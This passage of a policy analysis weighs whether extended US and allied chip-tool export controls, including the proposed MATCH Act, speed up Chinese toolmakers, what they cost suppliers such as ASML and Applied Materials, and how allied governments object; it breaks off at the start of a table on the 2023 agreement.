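China was planning to make its own chip tools before the present era of chip controls, which Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, dates to April 2018, when the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. Allen traces China's plans back to a 2006 programme that called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. Under a government roadmap of September 2015, Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm production by 2020 and 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm production by 2025. China was also to produce immersion lithography machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

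The plans are good evidence of what the government wanted, but they don't show that chipmakers would have gone along with it. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar and two colleagues, argues instead that the controls got chipmakers to buy Chinese tools after years of official pressure had failed to. It says that Chinese tools held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the home market before the controls, despite state support since 2014, because customers did not want them. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), which draws heavily on unnamed people in the industry, agrees that Chinese plants would have stayed reluctant without the controls.

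The memory maker YMTC is a difficult case for both sides. In 2019, it and its suppliers put more than 800 people to work full time removing American technology from its supply chain. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the time, so the controls themselves cannot have caused the effort. But YMTC acted out of fear of future controls, prompted by what Washington had done to ZTE.

This fear would remain even if Congress dropped the MATCH Act. Chinese officials have also started to require purchases of domestic tools, which they once only encouraged. According to American Affairs, officials issued unwritten guidance in late 2025 asking companies that build new plants to buy at least half of their tools in China, and they usually reject proposals that fall short. The guidance seems to apply mainly to older kinds of chip. If the account is right, those plants must buy Chinese tools whatever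 the United States does next, so a new control would change their behaviour less than the 2022 rules did.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, describes a related effect, in which Chinese plants "design out" American tools and replace them with Chinese, Japanese or European ones. Applied Materials, which loses business this way, helped pay for the report. The report mostly criticizes controls that the United States imposes alone, and it recommends incentives for allies to join in. That is closer to the aim of the MATCH Act than to ASML's position.

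### Market share at home and abroad

The best public data by type of tool come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its July 2025 study covers world market shares from 2019 to 2024, and *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026) adds another year of data.

| Type of tool | Change in China's world share, 2019–2024 | China's world share, 2025 | Main Chinese makers |
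|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mechanical planarisation (CMP), which polishes wafers flat | +8 points | 12.6% | Hwatsing |
| Etching and cleaning | +6 points | 10.2% | Naura, AMEC |
| Deposition | +6 points | 9.8% | Naura, Piotech, AMEC |
| Lithography | Close to zero | 0.2% | SMEE |

In 2025 Chinese makers of ion implanters gained 2.8 percentage points of market share, after losing share over the previous five years. Chinese companies lost share in every major category of assembly, packaging and test tools.

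CSET's figures cover worldwide revenue and do not show where sales took place. Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market is much higher. Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026) puts Chinese tools at about 35 per cent of those installed in China in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) cites a range of 20 to 30 per cent, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier.

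The lower range is probably more accurate if market share is measured in money. For 2023, Allen gives Chinese toolmakers 3.2 per cent of world supply and 9.6 per cent of the home market. If they sold almost everything at home, China must have made up about a third of world demand. At the same ratio, CSET's figures for 2025 imply home shares of about 31 per cent in etching and cleaning, 29 per cent in deposition and less than 1 per cent in lithography. An overall home share of 35 per cent would require a world share of nearly 12 per cent, and only CMP exceeds that among the four tool types in the table. The 35 per cent may well be a share of machines rather than of spending, which would count a cheap cleaning tool the same as a $60 million scanner.

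There is little sign of large sales abroad. *Chinese semiconductor firms report strong performances* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, mentions packaging tools that ACM Research sold to a Singapore-based company and a North American one. But American Affairs cites 2025 reports that TSMC had stopped using Chinese tools in its 2 nm plants.

### Whether the sales pay for improvement

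Revenue at the Chinese toolmaker AMEC is now more than five times what it was in 2020, and at Piotech about 13 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) gives average growth in 2025 of 30.5 per cent for Chinese toolmakers and 9.3 per cent for the leading foreign ones.

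Chinese chip-tool makers' profits are less impressive than their sales growth. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, examined the accounts of ten listed companies for the first half of 2026. Nine raised revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent, but most did not raise their gross margins, and the two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling tools. In Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026), the head of a Chinese equipment association says that dozens of companies now make much the same products. Price wars among them leave less money for research, at least until some merge or fail.

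The experience Chinese suppliers gain from the controls may matter more than the profit. American Affairs reports that AMEC and Naura replaced American suppliers at YMTC and CXMT, and learned things there that they could not have learned in a laboratory. Running a tool on thousands of wafers reveals faults that no trial would. This is probably the best-supported step in the argument that controls speed up China's suppliers, although the evidence comes from interviews rather than measured performance.

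### Older and newer chips

Most of the gains seem to be in tools for older chips. Global Times cites a Chinese financial newspaper that put the share of Chinese equipment in mature production at 35 per cent in 2024 and 55 per cent in 2025. If the 2025 figure is comparable with the 35 per cent for all plants, and purchases are split evenly between mature and advanced plants, the Chinese share in advanced plants is only 15 per cent. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sources.

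Shivakumar and colleagues also think the gains are probably in mature production. Their example is Naura, which reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm chips. They write that Chinese toolmakers have exceeded a 30 per cent target for 2025. If they mean the target in the 2015 roadmap, the comparison is wrong, because that target applied to equipment for 20 to 14 nm production.

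CSET's figures for one demanding type of tool are consistent with this. Atomic layer deposition builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, and the most advanced chips depend on it. Chinese companies had less than 1 per cent of the market for these tools in 2024, compared with 10 per cent for physical vapour deposition, an older method.

Memory is the main exception. American Affairs says that YMTC and CXMT use AMEC's etching tools in volume, and flash memory is difficult to etch. It predicts that Chinese toolmakers will apply this experience to logic chips. That seems plausible for etching, but etching experience would not give them a lithography machine.

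### What would show that controls caused the growth

A rise in Chinese toolmakers' sales after 2022 does not by itself show that the controls caused it. China's tool market grew from $30.0 billion in 2021 to $46.7 billion in 2025, according to Yole Group's *Market and Technology Trends*, so Chinese toolmakers would have sold more even with the same share. If their share rose from 10 to 25 per cent over that period, their sales would have risen from $3.0 billion to $11.7 billion, compared with $4.7 billion at a constant 10 per cent. Market growth alone would then explain about a fifth of the increase, and the rest would need another explanation.

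Export controls may have raised Chinese toolmakers' sales, but so may subsidies, lower prices, ordinary technical progress and the memory boom. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times its level a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026), and the company is spending heavily on new capacity. The controls affect who receives that money, because CXMT can no longer buy American tools. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the boom on Chinese toolmakers' sales to CXMT from the effect of the controls.

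To separate the causes, a researcher must estimate what Chinese toolmakers would have sold without the controls. Three comparisons could help, though none would fully isolate the controls' effect.

China's share of the deposition market rose by about one point a year from 2019 to 2024 and by 2.4 points in 2025, which looks like an acceleration. Its share in etching and cleaning rose at a roughly constant pace over the whole period. In CMP, its share jumped from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, just after the first big rule, and has grown slowly since. Allen found that research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

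Stockpiling makes it harder to tell from market share when Chinese toolmakers grew. Chinese plants rushed to buy foreign tools before the next round of controls, which temporarily lowered Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases. Suppose the plants bought $10 billion of Chinese tools and $40 billion of foreign ones in one year, then $10 billion and $30 billion in the next. The Chinese share would rise from 20 to 25 per cent even though Chinese toolmakers' sales had not grown.

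Allen notes that China made its fastest progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States had no export controls. This shows that China can advance without restrictions to spur it. But the comparison doesn't show that controls slow China down, because solar equipment is much simpler than chipmaking equipment, and governments tend to control the products that China finds hardest to make.

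The most useful test would compare, for each type of tool, what YMTC bought after losing its American suppliers in late 2022 with what a similar Chinese plant bought while keeping its own. Outsiders cannot make this comparison properly because Chinese chipmakers rarely publish what they buy. It would also understate the effect of the controls if the second plant had bought Chinese tools as a precaution.

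The controls very likely increased Chinese toolmakers' sales, especially to plants that suddenly lost an American supplier. Nobody has shown how large the effect was. An estimate for the 2022 rules would not apply directly to the MATCH Act, because until now Chinese plants have been able to buy tools from Japan and the Netherlands instead. By Nikkei Asia's count, China imported more than $42 billion of chip tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands between 2020 and 2025.

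### Lithography and component makers

China aimed for half of its 90 nm lithography machines to be Chinese-made by 2020, but in 2024 Chinese companies had only 4 per cent of the world market for i-line machines, an even older type. *Made in China 2025*, by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, found that China generally missed its goals in markets with a few strong incumbents and high barriers to entry.

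Supporters of controls can cite this failure as evidence that money and determination were not enough. Opponents can point out that ASML was free to sell China its immersion machines for most of the period, so SMIC had no reason to put up with a poor Chinese one. The failure therefore does not show what would happen if SMIC had no alternative.

The immersion machine that SMIC appears to be testing comes from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that the toolmaker SiCarrier partly owns. According to American Affairs, the machine is probably intended for 28 nm production, and it reportedly uses a laser from RSLaser and a wafer stage from U-Precision. Claims about how much of the machine is Chinese-made cannot be verified. In July 2026 The Information reported that an unnamed Chinese company had begun manufacturing an immersion machine, though analysts have questioned whether China can increase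 output.

Reports on EUV are even less certain. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine partly from components of older ASML machines, and aimed to make working chips by 2028. American Affairs says that people in the industry have seen no independent proof that the prototype generates EUV light. If the Reuters report is accurate, it supports the view that access to foreign equipment helps China build replacements.

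There is little public evidence on Chinese component makers. Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, reports that late component deliveries could delay revenue from the toolmakers' AI orders. This is consistent with the claim that components are a weak point for Chinese toolmakers, but the AI boom has also strained component suppliers everywhere.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

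On 4 July 2019 Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea. The materials were hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning wafers, photoresist for EUV lithography, and fluorinated polyimide film for flexible displays. Japan cited security concerns, but the decision came during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour.

Korean companies replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride quickly. Imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. Soulbrain and SK Materials, two Korean chemical companies, increased production of high-purity grades, and Korean chipmakers qualified products they had previously had little reason to test.

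By contrast, Korea still bought most of its imported photoresist from Japan, which supplied about 93 per cent in 2018 and about 77 per cent in 2022. Some of the replacement EUV resist came from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR had a joint venture, so some imports from outside Japan still depended on a Japanese company.

The same government restricted both materials on the same day, and the same chipmakers had the same reason to look for other suppliers, so the difference in outcome must come largely from the materials and from who else could make them. Comparing the two materials is therefore more informative than counting how much Korea replaced.

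Japan's restrictions on exports to Korea resemble a control on packaging materials fairly closely, since those also come from a few Japanese chemical companies and the main hurdle for a new supplier is often the customer's approval. But Japan never stopped the trade, because it kept granting licences, and it lifted the restrictions on all three materials in March 2023. Korea could also turn to other countries, and the American company DuPont agreed to make EUV photoresist in Korea. China would have fewer such options if the United States and its allies acted together. The case provides very little evidence about lithography machines, which no chemical company can produce by refining what it already makes.

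### Satellites without American parts

In October 1998 Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the US arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), effective March 1999. It wanted to stop American satellite makers from helping China improve its rockets. ITAR had no de minimis threshold, so a single controlled American part could bring a whole European satellite under US law. The French company Alcatel responded with satellites that it advertised as "ITAR-free", and a Chinese rocket launched the first one in 2005.

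Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law, cites it in Townhall as a reason to reject the MATCH Act. He says the 1998 law gave foreign companies an incentive to avoid American technology and that Congress took nearly 15 years to correct it.

American satellite makers did lose market share, though estimates of the loss vary. By one widely quoted estimate, the US share of the commercial market fell from 83 per cent in 1999 to 50 per cent in 2008. By another, it fell from 73 per cent in 1995, four years before the controls, to about 25 per cent in 2005. Orders also collapsed after the telecoms bust of 2001, and European makers were already strong competitors. The ITAR-free satellites can explain only a small part of the loss, because Chinese rockets launched fewer than ten of them. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, stopped offering them in 2013 after learning that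 an American supplier had sold it controlled parts as uncontrolled ones.

The law also did some of what Congress intended. Chinese rockets launched no Western-built communications satellites for nearly six years, from mid-1999 to 2005, so China's launch industry lost that business.

The satellite controls most closely resemble the parts of the MATCH Act that would cover foreign goods with any controlled US content, and proposals to restrict American components in ASML's machines. Both would give allied companies a reason to find other suppliers, as Alcatel did. But Europe never matched the satellite controls, whereas the MATCH Act would try to make allies adopt similar restrictions. A toolmaker would also find it much harder to escape US law than a satellite maker did, because the foreign direct product rules cover chips made with American equipment as well as American parts. The satellite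 case is weak evidence that controls would make Chinese toolmakers improve faster, because it is mainly about Europeans replacing Americans.

### A light source, an etching tool and a packaging material

Whether a control slows China or helps its suppliers depends partly on what has held the Chinese alternative back. A ban delays China by years if the alternative does not work well enough, but it removes the main obstacle if the alternative works and customers will not try it.

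A light source for DUV lithography is closer to the first case. RSLaser's main difficulty is probably technical, and more orders would not solve it directly. But if a ban took effect and 300 of the ASML machines in China each needed a new laser chamber once a year, RSLaser would have 300 potential orders a year that now go to Cymer and Gigaphoton. The Chinese plants would have to accept more stoppages and lower yields in the meantime. A ban would therefore probably slow China for some years, but it would also give RSLaser the customers it has lacked.

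Controls on etching tools would probably do more to speed up China's own suppliers than to slow China. By the end of 2024 AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers of two main types, according to American Affairs, and Chinese plants already buy them in large numbers. A ban on all foreign etching tools would send most of the remaining orders to AMEC and Naura, and would hurt China only in the few steps where their tools are still inadequate. A control on foreign tools for those steps, or on the foreign generators that Chinese etching tools need, would do more damage for each sale that foreign suppliers lost.

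Accelerators need so little of a packaging material such as build-up film that the breadth of the control matters most. A ban on film for accelerators alone would give a Chinese supplier a reason to qualify its product but hardly any revenue. A countrywide ban would also give it the far larger Chinese market for film used in computers, servers and network equipment. Similarly, the House Select Committee's proposed ban on every tool for 300 mm wafers would give Chinese toolmakers nearly the whole domestic market for tools used to make ordinary chips, where their products are already good enough to sell.

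## What extended controls cost suppliers

If a control leaves the Chinese market to Chinese toolmakers, foreign toolmakers lose those sales. Foreign suppliers would also lose income from servicing machines already sold and spend more on checking customers and applying for licences. American component makers also risk losing customers, because toolmakers in allied countries may replace American parts to escape US law.

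### How much the toolmakers earn in China

Most of the annual figures in the table come from Nikkei Asia's analysis of company filings, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. The companies' financial years end in different months, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Company | Sales to China | Share of revenue | More recent share or forecast |
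|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | About €9.5 billion (2025) | 29.1% | About 20% expected in 2026 |
| Tokyo Electron | About ¥1 trillion (year to March 2025) | Over 40% | About 35% expected in the year to March 2026 |
| Applied Materials | $8.53 billion (year to October 2025) | 30% | 25% in the quarter to October 2026 |
| Lam Research | $6.21 billion (year to June 2025) | 34% | Below 30% expected in 2026 |
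| KLA | $4.01 billion (year to June 2025) | 33% | Below 30% expected in 2026 |

China's share of suppliers' revenue has fallen largely because sales elsewhere have grown. ASML expects total revenue of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). If China accounts for a fifth of that, ASML would earn about €8.9 billion there, only 6 per cent less than in 2025. At Applied Materials, China's share of quarterly revenue fell from 29 to 25 per cent over a year, even though sales there rose by about 35 per cent, to $2.64 billion (Reuters' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026)).

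Earlier controls reduced sales, but other Chinese orders hid much of the loss. In late 2022 Applied Materials expected the first tool rules to cost it as much as $2.5 billion in the following financial year. But by 2024 the five toolmakers' combined China revenue was 66 per cent higher than in 2022, because Chinese plants were buying so many unrestricted tools.

Applied's finance chief later estimated that US restrictions had closed off the equivalent of about 10 per cent of the Chinese market in the 2024 financial year and more than twice that in 2025. If the closed share in 2025 was one-fifth, and Applied would have sold at the same rate there as in the rest of the market, it lost about $2.1 billion in sales that year, or 7.5 per cent of its revenue (Chinese sales of $8.53 billion × 0.2 ÷ 0.8). Before BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, the company also expected the rule to cost it about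 $600 million in the 2026 financial year.

### Smaller suppliers

Some component makers depend on China more than their reported sales there suggest, because they sell to toolmakers that supply Chinese plants. Ichor, an American company, makes the systems that deliver gas inside etching and deposition tools. In recent years, roughly three-quarters or more of its sales have been to Lam and Applied Materials. If those two companies buy 75 per cent of what Ichor sells and send 30 per cent of their tools to China, about 23 per cent of Ichor's products end up there (0.75 × 0.30). Ultra Clean Holdings, which makes similar systems, earns more than half of its revenue from the same two customers.

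Carl Zeiss SMT depends even more on a single buyer, since its lithography optics go to ASML. It would lose an order for each machine that ASML could not ship to China or sell elsewhere.

Electronic materials, mainly build-up film for chip packaging, bring in only about 5 per cent of Ajinomoto's sales but a much larger share of its profit. A ban on film for Chinese AI accelerators would hardly affect the company, but a countrywide ban would also end its sales of film for Chinese computers and servers. Nittobo, which makes another packaging material, low-expansion glass cloth, would lose little from a control while its other customers were short of cloth, but would lose more once it had added capacity and needed more buyers.

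### An estimate of ASML's sales at risk

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (October 2026) reported that as much as $9 billion of ASML's Chinese sales was at risk, compared with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion of service revenue that people usually cite. A rough estimate of the loss can start from the €8.9 billion that ASML expects to earn in China in 2026.

The total needs almost no reduction to account for existing restrictions, because it includes no EUV machines and few, if any, restricted immersion models.

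ASML sold about €24.5 billion of machines worldwide in 2025, and 33 per cent of those sales, or about €8.1 billion, were to China. Its total Chinese revenue was €9.5 billion, so servicing and upgrades brought in about €1.4 billion. If they bring in the same amount in 2026, machines account for the other €7.5 billion of Chinese revenue.

Immersion machines probably made up about three-quarters of the roughly €8.9 billion in machine sales to China in 2024. Chinese buyers took roughly 90 of them that year at an average price of about €75 million, for a total of about €6.8 billion.

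The June amendment to the MATCH Act would leave some of this trade lawful. It would exempt existing foreign-owned plants and still let ordinary Chinese plants buy non-immersion lithography machines, unless officials added those machines to the list. ASML does not publish its sales by customer, so the table uses two guesses: that foreign-owned plants account for 10 per cent of each kind of sale, and that half of the remaining non-immersion machines go to plants the act covers.

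| Sales to China | Expected in 2026 | At risk under the June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines | €5.6 billion | €5.0 billion |
| Other machines | €1.9 billion | €0.9 billion |
| Servicing and upgrades | €1.4 billion | Up to €1.3 billion |
| Total | €8.9 billion | Up to €7.2 billion |

€7.2 billion (about $8.0 billion at $1.12 to the euro) is 16 per cent of ASML's expected revenue. The figure would fall to €5.9 billion, or 13 per cent, if US and Dutch officials licensed all the servicing.

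The published estimate of ASML's losses, $9 billion, is close to the value of its entire Chinese business, about $10 billion. It is reasonable as an upper bound but too high as a central estimate. ASML could lose that much if officials also designated its non-immersion machines as chokepoint items. They might do so because Chinese companies make few good ones.

ASML could also sell some of the machines elsewhere, since it says its planned output for 2027 and 2028 will not fully meet demand. If other customers took half of the immersion machines that China could no longer buy, the loss would fall to about €4.7 billion, or 11 per cent of revenue. Chinese orders may drop even without the act. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

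Analysts at the bank JPMorgan reached a similar figure for 2028, as Pascoe (2026) reports in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*. They estimate that the act would leave ASML's revenue that year about 10 per cent below plan and its earnings per share about 12 per cent lower. In their worst case, ASML would lose up to half of its income from servicing immersion machines in China, and Chinese demand for some of its equipment would fall by a third. Pascoe describes that equipment as less advanced, whereas Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026) describes it as advanced. The difference matters because immersion machines bring in about three times as much as the others.

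### Lost service income

On the 2025 figures, losing all its servicing revenue from China would reduce ASML's total revenue by only about 4 per cent. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That would be at least €4.6 billion a year, more than three times what ASML appears to earn from servicing in China. The number makes more sense as an estimate for new machines and servicing together.

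Service income is valuable because it continues when chipmakers stop buying new machines, but it is not always more profitable than selling machines. In its latest quarter, Applied Materials had an operating margin of 30.5 per cent on services and 39 per cent on chipmaking systems, according to Zacks' *AMAT Q4 Earnings Beat on Record Semiconductor Systems Sales*.

A servicing rule would cost American toolmakers less than it would cost ASML or Tokyo Electron, because American firms already need licences to work at advanced Chinese plants. The American firms would mainly lose work at older plants owned by SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

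### Compliance work

BIS estimates that filling in a licence application takes about half an hour, but this leaves out most of the work. Before applying, an exporter has to classify the product, find out who will use it and look into any red flags. Afterwards, it has to keep records and meet the licence conditions.

Waiting for an export licence can cost a supplier more than the paperwork. Suppose Alder Tools, the fictional Oregon company, has a finished $10 million deposition machine and waits 90 days for a licence decision. If its cost of capital is 8 per cent a year, the delay costs about $197,000 ($10 million × 0.08 × 90 ÷ 365). The customer may also cancel and buy from a supplier that can deliver sooner.

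Compliance costs small companies the largest share of their revenue. A valve maker with sales of $50 million that hires three specialists at $150,000 each spends 0.9 per cent of its revenue on them. Applied Materials would have to spend about $310 million a year to match that share. The MATCH Act could bring many small companies under export controls for the first time, because at covered plants it would restrict almost any product that contains a chip.

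Mistakes are expensive too, as Applied Materials' $252 million settlement shows. A careful company may therefore turn down lawful orders, and a count of licence applications would not include those lost sales.

### Removing American parts

Japanese or European toolmakers could redesign their machines to avoid American parts, much as Reinsch and colleagues describe Chinese plants avoiding American tools. American component makers would then lose sales outside China too.

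That loss could exceed the value of the parts that go to China. Suppose a Japanese company sells 200 etching tools a year, 60 of them to China, and each contains an American power generator worth $600,000. If the company replaced the generator only in the tools it sells to China, the American supplier would lose $36 million a year in sales. But designing, testing and stocking two versions of a tool is costly, so the company might replace the generator in all 200, and the supplier would lose $120 million a year.

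How likely a toolmaker is to replace an American generator depends on the legal method. Switching to a non-American one could exempt the whole machine from a rule based on American content, but not from a rule based on the chips inside the machine. Even under a chip-based rule, the toolmaker might want a non-American generator in case the United States cut off its supply of American ones.

Changing a part also takes time, because chipmakers usually want to test a modified tool before they use it in production. ASML would find it especially hard to replace American parts, since its own subsidiary in California makes light sources. There is little public evidence that allied toolmakers have removed American parts on a large scale, so this cost is still mostly a risk.

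### What happened to American suppliers after earlier controls

The best-known study of these costs is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three colleagues. It uses supply-chain data to identify American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls, and compares them with others that sold only to unrestricted Chinese customers.

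Over the 20 days after an announcement, the affected suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 per cent more than would otherwise be expected. The average loss in market value was $857 million, and the total was $130 billion. The suppliers' sales, profits and employment also fell relative to the comparison group, and banks lent them less.

The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. This is consistent with companies turning down lawful business to stay safe, although some of those customers may have left because they no longer trusted American suppliers. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers made up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries.

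The study covers many industries, so its averages may not hold for toolmakers. Its data come mostly from before the AI boom. The $130 billion measures investors' fears in the first few weeks, not the companies' later losses. Applied Materials' shares rose by about 48 per cent in roughly the first ten months of 2026, while the MATCH Act was before Congress.

*Decoupling Risks* (2025) is a newer report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. It estimates that if American chip companies lost the whole Chinese market, they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and their research spending would fall by about $14 billion. That fall is 18 per cent of the lost sales, close to the share of revenue that these companies normally spend on research. The estimate therefore seems to rest on the assumption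 that research spending falls in line with sales, which is the point in dispute. It also covers sales of chips, not of chipmaking tools.

### Research spending

Applied Materials spent more on research in its 2025 financial year despite selling less to China, although toolmakers often argue that those sales pay for the research that keeps them ahead. Its research spending rose from $3.2 billion in 2024 to $3.6 billion in 2025, while its China revenue fell from about $10.1 billion to $8.53 billion. Sales elsewhere more than replaced the loss, so total revenue grew by 4 per cent, to $28.37 billion (Applied Materials (2025)).

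ASML's research budget has also held up. The company forecast research costs of about €1.2 billion for the last quarter of 2025, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*, and ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) gives €1.3 billion for the second quarter of 2026. This is weaker evidence because ASML's sales to China have fallen only slightly.

The companies can afford extended controls because of demand from AI data centres. ASML expects its revenue to grow by about €12 billion in 2026, which is more than it earns in China. Applied Materials expects spending on chipmaking tools to rise by more than 30 per cent in 2027. In its latest quarter it spent $2.4 billion on dividends and share buybacks, compared with $1.59 billion on all operating expenses, including research. It could therefore lose a good deal of Chinese profit without having to cut research.

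But the accounts can't show how much the companies would have spent on research if they had also kept the Chinese sales. AI demand replaces those sales only when a supplier is short of capacity, as ASML expects to be in 2027 and 2028, because each machine that China doesn't get can then go to another customer. A supplier with spare capacity could have served both. Companies also base research spending partly on the size of the market they expect, so losing China could discourage work on the tools that Chinese plants buy in large numbers to make older chips.

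The claim that lost Chinese sales reduce research at the largest toolmakers has little support in their accounts so far. It would become stronger if the AI boom ended. Chipmakers cut their orders sharply in a downturn, and a toolmaker without China would then have fewer customers while it paid for projects that last a decade. The claim may be truer of smaller component makers, which have less cash and benefit less directly from AI.

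### Why American toolmakers could gain when the industry loses

If allies matched US controls, American companies would not regain the sales they had lost to backfill, but they could still be better off. The table uses invented figures for the tools that advanced Chinese plants buy in a year.

| Suppliers | No controls | US controls alone | US and allied controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | $5 billion | 0 | 0 |
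| Allied | $4 billion | $7 billion | 0 |
| Chinese | $1 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |

Once the allies match US controls, their companies no longer earn the extra $3 billion they could spend competing with American companies elsewhere. Chinese plants also buy fewer tools in total, so they make fewer chips, and chipmakers in other countries may expand to fill the gap. Suppose those chipmakers buy another $3 billion of tools, half from American toolmakers. American toolmakers would then earn $1.5 billion more than under US controls alone and allied toolmakers would earn $5.5 billion less, a combined drop of $4 billion.

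This helps explain why a report that Applied Materials helped fund recommends incentives for allies to join the controls. It applies best to etching and deposition, where American companies compete directly with Tokyo Electron, and hardly at all to lithography, because no American toolmaker would win the orders that ASML lost.

The MATCH Act would also tighten the rules for American companies, so an American toolmaker could improve its position against Tokyo Electron and still earn less than it does now. American component makers have less to gain, because those that supply Japanese or Dutch toolmakers would lose sales whenever those toolmakers could not ship a machine to China.

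## What extended controls cost allied governments, and how China retaliates

Extended controls could cost allied companies sales, and the MATCH Act would make their governments either change their export laws by a date that Congress sets or let US officials decide which Dutch, German and Japanese machines may go to China. Those governments would also face Chinese retaliation, which has already hurt carmakers and mineral buyers in several allied countries.

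Lost tax revenue would be a small part of the cost. ASML pays roughly €2 billion a year in income tax. If its profit fell by 12 per cent, as JPMorgan's analysts expect for 2028, it would pay about €240 million less. That is about 0.05 per cent of the roughly €500 billion that Dutch public bodies collect each year, though it leaves out taxes from ASML's suppliers and staff. The Dutch lawmaker Nicole Maes calls the act "disastrous" for ASML and therefore for the Dutch economy. The direct losses don't support her claim about the economy, but a serious dispute with China might.

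### Who decides on a Dutch sale

The Dutch government's main objection is that another country could overrule its decisions. Its foreign ministry says that each country sets its own export rules. *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told POLITICO that "extraterritorial measures run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners." IO+ adds that the Dutch prefer to judge licences case by case and to cooperate with other countries voluntarily.

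The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated the objection in Beijing on 25 November 2026, and a week later Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress. Its main argument was that the United States could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, as The Hague Insider reports in *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

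The European Commission agrees with the Dutch. After a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies must agree on controls and not impose them on each other. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), summarising POLITICO's reporting, says Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands. UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker* adds Ireland. Poland's deputy minister, Michał Baranowski, was more neutral and asked both sides to work together on China instead of threatening each other.

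Šefčovič also said that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". This is true only if leakage means illegal sales. ASML's $2.98 billion of sales to restricted Chinese companies in 2024 appear to have been legal under Dutch law, and the act's sponsors want to stop such sales.

Japan would face the same deadline, but its government has said much less about the act in public. Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa said in an October 2026 speech that Japan should keep its lead in chipmaking tools, parts and materials and use it as a strength, according to a Chinese-language report by United Daily News. His remark could support either restricting these goods or selling them. Japan may be quieter because it is in a worse dispute with China and needs American support.

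### The American reply

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, told a Dutch newspaper that the United States and the Netherlands share a security interest. According to IO+, he warned that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. The sponsors also argue that American toolmakers shouldn't have to give up business that their foreign competitors can keep.

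Another American argument is that a company that benefits from US technology accepts US conditions on where its products go. ASML's scanners contain chips made with American equipment and often a light source from California. The argument is persuasive for a new shipment of light sources, because ASML can refuse the terms and buy elsewhere. It is weaker for a chip from a Taiwanese factory that bought its American machines years before the condition existed.

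A Dutch court rejected a similar American claim in 1982. President Reagan had barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, then refused to deliver instruments it had promised. The district court in The Hague ordered delivery because Sensor was Dutch and the United States had no accepted basis in international law for controlling the sale. The Dutch objection is therefore much older than the MATCH Act, though the ruling would not settle a dispute over the foreign direct product rule.

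### How long the 2023 agreement took

The agreement that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached in Washington in January 2023 is the best guide to how fast allies can move. The three governments never published its terms. The Netherlands and Japan later presented their controls as national decisions, and neither country's rules named China as the target.

| Step | Date | Days since the first US rule |
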